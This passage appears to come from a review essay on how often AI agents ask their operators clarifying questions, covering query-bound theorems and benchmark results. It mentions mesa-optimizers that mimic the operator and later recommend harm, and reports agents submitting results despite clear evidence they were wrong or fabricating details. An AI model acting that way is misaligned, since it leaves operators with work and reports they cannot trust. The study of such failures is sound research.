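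Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent makes 1,000 queries in 1,000,000 steps. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, so the agent has to guess in those sections. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result also requires the operator's policy, the rule that gives an action for every situation, to belong to a set simple enough to learn. It is enough for the set to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the situations can force on the best possible learner. A finite VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains every combination of actions, is also enough if the situations are random enough not to concentrate too heavily in any small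 region. The sections in the negative result break both conditions, because every combination of actions is possible and the number of sections grows with T.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites only the negative half of the earlier paper's results, describing it as a proof that agents must query at a linear rate or risk catastrophe. That is true in general, but not when the operator's policy comes from a learnable set. For that case, the earlier paper gives a four-step algorithm.

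1. The agent starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole set, all with equal weight.
2. With a small probability, it asks the operator and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and checks which action that policy recommends.
4. If the operator has already shown it the same action in a similar enough situation, it takes the action. If not, it asks.

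The weights limit how often the agent chooses differently from the operator. The check in step 4 limits the harm when it does, because the agent only copies actions from nearby situations. Queries become rare because each answer also covers nearby situations, and a limited space fits only so many separate neighbourhoods.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, for a run of length T in n dimensions, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In one dimension, a run a million times as long has a hundredth of the regret and a tenth of the query rate. The agent has to know the run's length in advance, or restart with a longer estimate as it goes, because a longer run requires a stricter standard of similarity.

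### When the agent's own actions shape what comes next

In that model, the agent and the operator face the same situations, and avoiding catastrophe is the only goal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) removed both restrictions in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent has to earn rewards in a world where one choice can permanently rule out others. In their simplest example, one of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards. The agent can't tell which is which on its own, and it can't undo its choice after trying one, but asking the operator once solves the problem.

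The proof builds the agent in stages. It starts with an ordinary learning algorithm designed to receive the right answer after every step, and adapts it to learn from a random sample of answers. It then adds the rule for asking in unfamiliar situations. The last stage leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that its total loss of reward is at most (T + 1) times its regret in the catastrophe model. That regret shrinks as T grows, so the loss per step approaches zero.

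Both the loss and the number of queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out constants and logarithms. The table shows the resulting query rate if all the constants are 1.

| Dimensions (n) | Rate over 10,000 steps | Rate over 1,000,000 steps | Steps needed for a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 96% | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask much less. But with 100 dimensions the theorem guarantees almost nothing in practice, and Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The bound is this weak because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with answers, and the number of neighbourhoods to cover grows exponentially with n.

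### Asking when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses no measure of similarity. Its learner, an imitator, operates in a world that never resets and tries to act as its operator would. The operator can be inconsistent, choosing gloss paint on some days and matt on others for no clear reason. The imitator starts with a possibly infinite list of models of the operator and gives each a prior weight. It then repeats the following steps.

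1. It updates the weights, using only the actions that the operator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. It acts according to these probabilities, and asks the operator with whatever probability is left over.

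Suppose two models remain. One gives gloss a probability of 70% and matt 30%, and the other gives each 50%. The imitator chooses each option with the lower of its two probabilities, so it chooses gloss 50% of the time and matt 30%, and asks the remaining 20% of the time. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t. Cohen and colleagues proved that

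E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the correct model. The sum stays below this limit however long the run lasts, so the imitator has to ask less and less. It may never stop entirely. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, while the expected number of queries would keep growing as about 2√T. The theorem implies that this number can grow no faster than T^(2/3).

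Questions die out because the imitator asks only when its remaining models disagree, and the operator's answers then tend to count against the wrong ones. A model that keeps predicting badly loses weight until the imitator drops it, which limits the total amount of disagreement.

A second theorem, about safety, shows that the correct model stays on the imitator's shortlist throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely than the operator to choose a given action by itself. If the operator would never use poisonous paint, neither will the imitator. A smaller α makes this protection more reliable but keeps more models on the list, which leads to more queries.

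*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the paper, presents the rule as a defence against "mesa-optimizers", learned programs that pursue goals of their own. Such a program might predict the operator perfectly for years and then recommend something terrible. The correct model's prediction would then differ from the program's, so the imitator would ask the operator.

The paper includes a small simulation of a travel agency whose three demanding clients each want a certain mix of restaurants. The imitator had to choose among 531,441 models of the employee who knows their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Most steps involved no client, and the questions amounted to about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations in each run. The theorem is a poor guide to this figure because, if all the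 models start with equal weight, its limit on the sum is about 10⁵⁰, while the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length.

### What happens to the bounds as systems consider more possibilities

The theorems all assume a fixed set of hypotheses, but a more capable system will usually consider a larger set. In the imitator's case, α has to be smaller than w, so the limit grows roughly as 1/w⁴. If each new two-way distinction doubles the number of equally likely models, it multiplies the limit by 16 and the number of queries that the theorem allows by about 2.5. Twenty new distinctions would multiply the number of allowed queries by about 100 million.

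The worst case is when nearly all the models agree with the correct one nearly all the time, because each answer then eliminates very few of them. If half the models are wrong about each question, twenty answers can settle twenty differences between the models. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggested that designers could start with a run of queries to raise the weight of the correct model before the imitator acts alone.

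A newer theorem depends much less on the number of hypotheses. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, designed an agent that seeks rewards but believes they could be far worse than any it has received. Once it is used to high rewards, it expects to lose by trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted AI system, whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold. It also does so at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. Its shortfall from the best mentor over T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3), and the prior weight w of the correct hypothesis enters the bound only as ln(1/w). Twenty new distinctions add about 14 to this logarithm.

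This bound limits lost reward, not the number of queries, but it suggests that the approach can work even with a vast set of hypotheses. The random handovers follow a fixed schedule whatever the size of the set, and they become rare slowly. At the millionth step the probability of a handover is still 1%, and each one lasts several steps.

For the agents that rely on similarity, the number of dimensions matters more. The more features a system tracks, the more ways a situation can be unfamiliar, and the rule for asking does not depend on whether a feature is important. If wind speed is one of the dimensions, the agent has to ask about calm days and windy days separately, as Soares imagined. Leaving wind out of the description would reduce the number of answers needed, but that choice requires some knowledge of what matters to people. The circularity argument therefore applies to the choice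 of description, even though the algorithm itself never has to judge relevance.

General knowledge could supply much of what a system would otherwise have to ask about. In both of Plaut's papers on agents with a mentor, the agents start out knowing nothing about their surroundings and learn only from queries. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of data would remove the need to cover the whole space with questions and could greatly improve the bounds. A language model trained on millions of pages about people would start with far more knowledge than these agents.

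### When no hypothesis is right

All these guarantees also require the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses. Otherwise, the learner can be confident in a wrong answer. If every model the imitator has of the operator predicts that the operator will accept any shade of red, the models agree and the imitator doesn't ask, even if the operator cares a great deal about the shade.

Taylor and colleagues warned that in "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, the number of answers a person has to give can grow exponentially when no hypothesis is exactly right. They drew on work by Szita and Szepesvári, who found in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that learning could become substantially slower, even for simple problems, when the learner's best hypothesis was allowed to be slightly wrong.

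A richer set of hypotheses is more likely to contain the truth or something close to it, but it also gives the learner more to rule out. Taylor and colleagues hoped for a procedure that detects when the world contains patterns none of its hypotheses can explain, and then flags its predictions as doubtful. They also suggested that a system might predict the answers to all possible questions jointly, without comparing separate hypotheses. Such a system might need only a "grain of truth", meaning that its beliefs are a mixture that includes a good set of predictions. Cohen and colleagues accept that no computer model will match a person exactly. They think it plausible, but did not prove, that a close enough model would still keep dangerous events unlikely.

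The agents that rely on similarity must measure it perfectly. If an agent's description of the world places smiling puppets close to smiling people, the agent will treat the puppets as familiar and won't ask about them. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

### Operators who err and tasks that change

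The theorems guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as its operator. An operator who runs a 1 in 10,000 risk at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely, and the learner's chance will be close to that. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have an operator who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such person exists.

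Queries get harder to answer as systems take on work that people can't do. In these papers, the system asks the operator what to do next, not what the operator meant. Someone who couldn't design a new drug can't demonstrate the next step in designing one, though they may know which side effects would be unacceptable.

The operator's answers also must not get worse over time. The papers by Plaut and colleagues assume that the operator follows a fixed policy. The analysis of the imitator allows the operator's behaviour to vary more, but its strongest safety results require that neither the operator nor the world responds differently depending on whether the operator or the imitator chose the earlier actions. An operator who becomes careless after many queries breaks this condition.

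New kinds of task can start the questions again. In the bounds that rely on similarity, the limit on queries depends on the greatest distance between any two situations, raised to the power of the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, doubling that distance multiplies this part of the bound by 1,024. A learner that meets only unfamiliar situations gains little from what it has learned. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that has no mentor but can decline to act. It leaves out the mentor partly because a capable one can be too expensive at scale. If every situation is far from all the familiar ones, this learner has no safe way to find out where acting would help, and sublinear regret is impossible.

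Suppose a system works on 100 kinds of task for 10,000 steps each, and that nothing it learns about one kind helps with another. If it makes √T queries in T steps on each kind, it asks 100 times about each, or 10,000 times in all. Its query rate stays at 1%. A system that spent the same million steps on a single kind would ask only 1,000 questions. Real tasks have more in common than this. What an operator says about poisonous paint on cars also applies to fences and toys, but it may not help a system that has moved on from painting to scheduling hospital appointments.

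## Do more capable systems ask more questions?

The evidence so far shows no clear trend in how often AI systems ask questions as they become more capable. Two of the strongest recent models ask far more often than most others, but models that do equally well on a set of tasks can differ more than tenfold in how often they ask. A short note in the instructions can also double how often the same model asks. Systems seem to ask more on harder tasks, so operators may get more questions as they hand over more difficult work.

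### Why questions are a poor count of ambiguities

A model with more knowledge can find more ambiguities in the same words. Su and Cardie give the example of "Who played Annie?" A model with knowledge of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 film versions could ask which one the user means, while a model with knowledge of only one has nothing to ask about.

But the number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of how many ambiguities it notices. The ten models in Su and Cardie's tests rarely asked, even when they could recognise an ambiguity. GPT-4 recognised only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions, far fewer than most of the others. If models asked about every ambiguity they noticed, GPT-4 would have asked much less often than the rest, but none of the models asked often enough for such a gap to show. Because the models asked so rarely, the tests could also miss a trend across the four successive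 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

Su and Cardie suggest that training is responsible. People tend to reward direct answers, so models learn to give them even when they could have recognised a gap. The study didn't test this explanation by training models differently.

When Su and Cardie gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked even fewer questions, although the wording was as ambiguous as before. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the passages mainly made the models more likely to call a question clear and didn't help them recognise ambiguity. A better-informed system may therefore answer more confidently without being any better at identifying which answer the user wants.

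*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and language models in a collaborative task and found that people rarely asked directly about ambiguous references. They guessed what was meant and sometimes had to clear up the confusion later. The language models sometimes asked straight away. A low rate of questions early in a task can therefore mean that the questions come later.

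### What developers tell their models about asking

Through training and written guidance, developers influence how often a model asks questions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, tells the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options. Claude should avoid assuming too much about what people "really" want and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity", so it has to judge which cases are genuine. The document also warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, which is a reason not to ask about everything.

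An older, more specific set of standing instructions from Anthropic told Claude to do its best with an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and to try to avoid asking more than one question per response. A model that followed this advice would ask at most one question at a time, however many ambiguities it noticed. OpenAI's policy of having agents fill in missing details themselves also favours acting over asking.

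Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much such instructions matter. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with missing information and let it question a simulated user who knew what was missing. They added different notes about the user to the model's instructions and ran the model 300 times with each version. The progress score is the average percentage of intermediate goals the model reached.

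| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 62.6 |
| Is waiting to answer questions, so don't guess | 266 | 64.9 |
| Is working on other things but available | 241 | 63.1 |
| Is very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0 |

The same model asked 124 questions when the user was very busy and 266 when the user was waiting. Its score was 39.3 with no one to ask. The first 124 questions raised the score by 16.7 points, and the additional 142 raised it by only another 8.9.

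How often the model asked also depended somewhat on what information was missing. It asked roughly one question per run when the user was waiting and the missing information was essential, and roughly one every five runs when the user was busy and agents could work out the information themselves.

### Models compared on the same tasks

Pu and colleagues also compared five of the best models at the start of 2026. They chose tasks on which models did reasonably well with full instructions, then removed one or two details from the instructions, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer. The resulting 285 tasks involved using software tools, doing office work in a simulated company, or repairing real code. Each model attempted each task three times. The table shows the share of runs in which it asked at least one question.

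| Model | Software tools | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Within a model family, greater capability had no consistent effect on how often models asked questions. On office work, Claude Opus asked less often than the smaller Sonnet, and Gemini Pro asked less often than the smaller Flash. On software tools, Pro asked more often than Flash, while Opus and Sonnet asked equally often.

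The kind of work made a large difference. Sonnet asked questions in 79% of its runs on office work but only 11% on code repair. One possible reason is that a coding agent can often find a missing detail by reading the code, but only a person can say which customers count as "top" in an office task.

GPT-5.2 asked most often on all three kinds of task. This helped in code repair, where the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 69% without a user to 91% with one, while Sonnet's share stayed at 79%. But a language model acting as a judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, and too little in 21%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%. A model can make both mistakes by asking about an unimportant detail and missing an important one.

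One result supports the idea that more thorough reasoning leads to more questions. Pu and colleagues tried several ways of instructing GPT-5.2 to work through the office tasks, and it asked the most questions when it had to make an explicit plan first. They suggest that planning reveals more uncertainties. If more capable systems plan further ahead, they may also find more to ask about.

### A test with nine newer models

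*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents that operate a web browser serve different people. In 38 of its 74 tasks, the agent looks for information on live websites. In the other 36, it acts on a copy of a real site, for example by sending an email or booking a stay.

A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, simulated 44 users, including experts, retired people, young adults, and managers working to a deadline. It rewrote each task in the user's words, often leaving something out or adding a condition, and answered up to five of the agent's questions per run. Nine models each attempted every task five times, once for each of four users and once with the original wording, for a total of 3,330 runs.

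The table's second column shows the average share of a task's requirements that the model met with the original wording. The next two columns show how often it asked at least one question when a simulated user had reworded the task. The last column shows how many of its questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

| Model | Requirements met | Asked, information tasks | Asked, action tasks | Total questions | About an omitted requirement |
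|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.5% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.6% | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.6% | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 72.9% | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.8% | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54.8% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.4% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |
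| Grok 4.6 | 68.4% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions most often. They are also the two most expensive of the tested models that have a list price, and price is a rough sign of general capability. This is what we would expect if more capable systems ask more questions.

But skill at these tasks doesn't predict how often a model asks. Across the nine models, the correlation between the share of requirements met and the rate of asking on action tasks is practically zero (about −0.03). MiniMax M3 asked in 40.3% of its runs on action tasks and Grok 4.6 in 2.8%, though they met almost the same share of requirements. The models come from different developers, so differences in training could easily hide an effect of capability or create the appearance of one.

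The higher rates on action tasks also include many requests for confirmation that users had asked for. Some simulated users wanted to review an email or a booking before the agent went ahead. Agents asked a question in 78% of those runs, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% of the runs in which the user told them to act.

The nine models asked 609 questions, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked more than twice as many questions as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each model's questions covered roughly 25 omitted requirements.

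### Whether more questions would have helped

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. The model asked an average of 2.4 questions per run. On the reworded tasks, the share of requirements it met changed from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

On action tasks with the original wording, which was already complete, the success rate fell from 58% to 47%. Five tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In those five, the simulated user had answered with a new condition, such as a year that didn't match the website's data, and the agent followed it and never completed the action.

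The simulated users often invented such details. In the main experiment, 78% of their answers contained something that wasn't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Li and colleagues scored the agents against the original task, so an agent could lose points by doing what its user had just asked, even if a real user might have been pleased with the result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether extra questions would help real people.

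Questions could also have fixed only some of the failures. Of the runs in which a model did worse on a reworded task than on the original, only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user hadn't mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong.

The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested needed information they never asked for. The study included DR Tulu-8B, GPT-5.4 and Tongyi-DR, a research agent with about 30 billion parameters. The table shows their results on one collection of research questions. Quality is the average score out of 100.

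| Agent | Quality, complete questions | Quality, most details removed | Asked when most details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 33.4 | 1.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 79.1 | 29.4 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 21.5 | 18.1% |

The two agents that did best on complete questions almost never asked for missing details, although their scores fell by about 60% without them. Both had special training for research, and Wen and colleagues believe that such agents also need explicit training to identify missing information. GPT-5.4 asked more often as more information was missing. It asked only 1.7% of the time when just the scope was missing, and 9.5% when just the technical terms were.

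DR Tulu-8B also detects more gaps than it asks about, because it tends to guess instead. On the questions from another collection that had the most information removed, it recognised a gap in 52% of its runs but asked the user in only 1%. Different training could make an agent like this ask in half of its runs without improving its ability to find ambiguities.

### Questions in everyday use

These experiments all used simulated users or none, but Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covers real users. In about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software company Cosmic, reports that on the most complex goals Claude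 asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and Claude's next stop.

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping. The most common ones were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
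- to get approval before acting (11%)

Only the first and third are clearly about what the user wants, and they make up about half of the total, so a count of all stops would overstate the number of ambiguities. Anthropic also warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features, such as a mode in which Claude plans before it acts, may affect how often it asks.

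A more capable model might ask less than its predecessor about any given task, but people tend to give better systems more ambitious work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used prices for freelance work to estimate that the average value of a Claude Code session rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. If more valuable tasks are also more complex, the number of questions per task could stay level or rise even while each new model needs less help with the old tasks.

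Anthropic's figures for its own staff suggest that people needed to step in less over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The intervention figures don't measure how often Claude asked questions. The staff's tasks and habits may also have changed, and the study didn't give successive versions of Claude the same work.

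Users also give Claude more autonomy as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from about 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to approve less in advance and step in more when something goes wrong, so they get fewer approval requests whatever the model's capability.

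### From one agent's questions to an operator's workload

On complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification in a larger share of turns, but people are involved in a smaller share of its individual actions. Among businesses and developers that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that a long task has too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

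An agent can also do a lot of work between messages from its user. In Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions, a typical session had around four turns, and each user message led to about ten actions (about 12 for experts and five for novices). People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so Claude settled most of the small choices without asking.

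The length of a turn matters as much as the share of turns that end in a question. If each turn lasts m minutes, a fraction q of turns end in a question, and one operator runs k agents at once, then

questions per hour = 60kq / m

The table's values are invented but loosely based on Anthropic's finding that the longest turns, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

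| Agents (k) | Minutes per turn (m) | Turns that end in a question (q) | Questions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 45 | 16% | 0.21 |
| 20 | 45 | 16% | 4.3 |
| 140 | 45 | 16% | 30 |
| 20 | 5 | 16% | 38 |

An agent that moves from the first row to the second asks twice as often per turn but less than a quarter as often per hour. An operator who can give 30 careful answers an hour could keep up with questions from 140 such agents. But those agents would finish about 187 turns an hour, and someone ought to check the work from most of the 157 that didn't end in a question.

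Anthropic notes that more capable models may finish the same work sooner, which shortens their turns. In the last row, work that took 45 minutes takes five minutes, and 20 agents are then enough to overwhelm the operator, although each asks no more questions per turn than before.

None of these studies counts the questions one person receives from several agents at once. Anthropic can't reliably group requests from other companies' agents into sessions. Its later study also left out use with no person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

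Some questions from parallel agents may never reach a person. Under Claude's constitution, when one instance of Claude directs others, it takes the role a developer or user would otherwise have. If one of those agents asks which finish to use on a car, the directing agent can answer from what it knows about the operator. This spares the operator a question, but the directing agent is predicting the operator's answer, with the same risk of error as in any other prediction.

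## Can systems tell which ambiguities their operators care about?

Current AI systems can identify many of the ambiguities that matter to their operators, and researchers can train them to do it better. This weakens premise 4 of the circularity argument, which says that a system must know what its operators value to identify those ambiguities, because partial knowledge learned in advance is enough to identify many of them. But most of the evidence comes from software and office work, where people have already shown what they care about, and the systems still ask many unnecessary questions.

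### Gaps that appear once work begins

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested whether coding agents know when they need to ask. They took 300 tasks that strong models could usually complete, half involving software repair and half involving database queries. Annotators then hid three to five "blockers" in each task. A blocker is information the agent needs that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory in the instructions. One task is to count "quick pit stops", but the instructions don't define "quick". Another is about countries in the Middle East, which different users would list differently. A third is about northern California, but the schools named in it are in southern California.

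The agent can't guess the missing information or find it in its files, but it can ask a simulated colleague, a language model that compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. The model provides the missing information if the question targets one of the blockers, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

An agent discovers most blockers only as it works. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the blockers when it had only the description of a database task, but it asked about 61% when it could also explore the database. An agent that filters its questions only once, before it starts, will miss most of what it needs to ask.

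The study's main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of two measures:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it asks about. The score is low if either is low. The table shows three ways of handling a task with five blockers, assuming each useful question finds a different blocker.

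| Questions asked | Blockers found | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |

An agent that finds four blockers with 50 questions scores less than half as much as one that asks only one good question.

The next table gives the results for four models from early 2026. A model solved a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

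| Work and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Databases, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
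| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The share of solved tasks fell so far partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to succeed. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently of the others, would find all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on database tasks.

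The precision scores are somewhat harsh because a sensible question about an ambiguity that isn't on the list counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers two blockers is counted as resolving only one.

### Three ways of failing to ask

The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that they were missing information. They asked between one and two questions per task. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used a column for economic resilience, even though the database had no such column according to the notes supplied with it.

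Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed that something was wrong but carried on. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong aim or made something up when it could have asked for help. In eight of them, it submitted its result despite having clear evidence that the result was wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad, poorly aimed questions on the database tasks. It needed an average of 6.6 questions per task to find about as many blockers as Claude found with 4.5 questions.

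Only Gemini's main problem was failing to select the right questions. Better selection wouldn't have helped the GPT models, which had detected too few ambiguities to select from. Claude's main problem was failing to act on doubts it already had.

### Newer models find more of the gaps

The best models now solve far more of these tasks. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a regularly updated ranking, listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Changes to the test may explain part of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, up from 24% in the original results for both kinds of work combined.

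Because an agent can rarely solve a task without resolving all of its blockers, the leading models must be finding most of the gaps that matter. The ranking doesn't show how many questions they ask to find them. At two minutes per answer, an operator would spend eight minutes if the agent found four blockers with four questions, but 100 minutes if it needed 50.

Earlier results for successive models are mixed. GPT-5.5 found 53% of the blockers, up from 25% for GPT-5.4, while the precision of its questions stayed at 53%. Claude Opus 4.7 found about as many blockers as Opus 4.6, but its questions were slightly less precise.

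### Which questions help

The details people most often leave out aren't necessarily the ones an agent most needs. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from reports of real software problems, and a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated how much each kind contributed to success. Information about the error itself, such as a crash message, contributed most, followed by details of how to make the repair. Software versions came third, although only 3% of the vaguest reports lacked them. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

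The user also has to be able to answer. Someone who has only reported a fault is unlikely to know "the middleware execution order", the sequence in which hidden parts of a program run, even if it might be useful, but can easily copy an error message from the screen. The questions users could answer tended to ask for something they could see or do, one precise value, or a short example.

As models asked more questions, users could answer a smaller share of them, and the agent's success rate levelled off. Poor questions may also do harm by adding irrelevant text to the agent's context.

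The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters that only asks questions. They rewarded it for asking questions that the report hadn't already answered, that fit the particular problem, that a user could answer, and that concerned the most important kinds of information. A separate agent then used the answers to attempt 250 repairs.

| Source of questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
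|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's questions raised the success rate by an average of 4.8 percentage points each, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5's. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions solved 24.4% of the tasks, barely more than the agent solved with no questions. On one task, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked none.

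CLARITI learned what matters from hundreds of earlier repairs, so it didn't have to ask each new user which kinds of information were important. This contradicts premise 5, that only queries can supply such knowledge. But GPT-5, now an old model, was better at detecting gaps that take a deep understanding of the code to notice. Learning good priorities doesn't help a small model ask about gaps it fails to notice.

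The study is a limited guide to real users because GPT-5 played the user, and a question counted as answerable only if the full report contained the answer. A real person might know things that aren't in the report, or might not remember everything in it.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

A good question can come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this by giving agents incomplete instructions and then supplying the missing detail at a set point in the work, whether or not the agent would have asked. The table shows how often agents using software tools succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Instructions with a missing goal leave out what the agent is supposed to produce, and those with a missing input leave out which data to use.

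| Missing detail | Known from the start | Supplied at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

Agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through did almost as well as those that knew it from the start. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about inputs helped less at the start, but its benefit declined more gradually, perhaps because agents could work out some of it by exploring.

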